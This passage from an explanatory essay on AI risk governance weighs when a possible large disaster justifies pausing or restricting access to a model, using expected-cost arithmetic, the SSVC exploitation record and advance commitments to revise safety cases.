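Suppose someone suggests that the path could also cause a $100 billion disaster. A pause that prevented 95% of that harm would be worthwhile if the probability were above about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. The pause would therefore be justified at one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000, and nobody can reliably tell those probabilities apart. A speculative disaster, if large enough, could then outweigh all the measured evidence.

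Ignoring disasters would be worse, since developers' highest thresholds exist to prevent them. Simple averages may give disasters too little weight, because society may recover more easily from 200 separate losses of $500 million than from one loss of $100 billion. Jackson and colleagues recommend breaking rare threats into parts that people can monitor, and warn that paying too much attention to rare threats may hide common attacks that are getting steadily worse. Anyone who proposes a pause because of a possible disaster should therefore describe the steps that would lead to it, say which ones tests have shown to be possible, and explain how the pause would stop it. They should also consider whether stopping defenders' work might make another disaster more likely.

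### When proof comes too late

SSVC records active exploitation only after someone has become a victim. For Harrow, that may be the day the thief copies its customer records. The rule avoids this delay because it doesn't require proof. In the example, a 2% chance of harm is enough to restrict access.

Restricting everything that might be dangerous would still be a mistake. If developers restricted access to 100 models, each with a 1% chance of causing the harm, they would spend $600 million to prevent $300 million of expected harm. When the evidence is that weak, a cheap control such as monitoring is a better fit.

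A decision can also come too late even when the evidence arrives in time. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to write down in advance how they will revise a safety case if monitoring reveals a new risk. They ask for even more foresight with open models, which nobody can withdraw. Before testing, the developer in the example could agree to restrict access the same day if the model passes one test. It could also agree to add a pause if the model passes an independent test too, since p would then be 55%, high enough to justify the pause.
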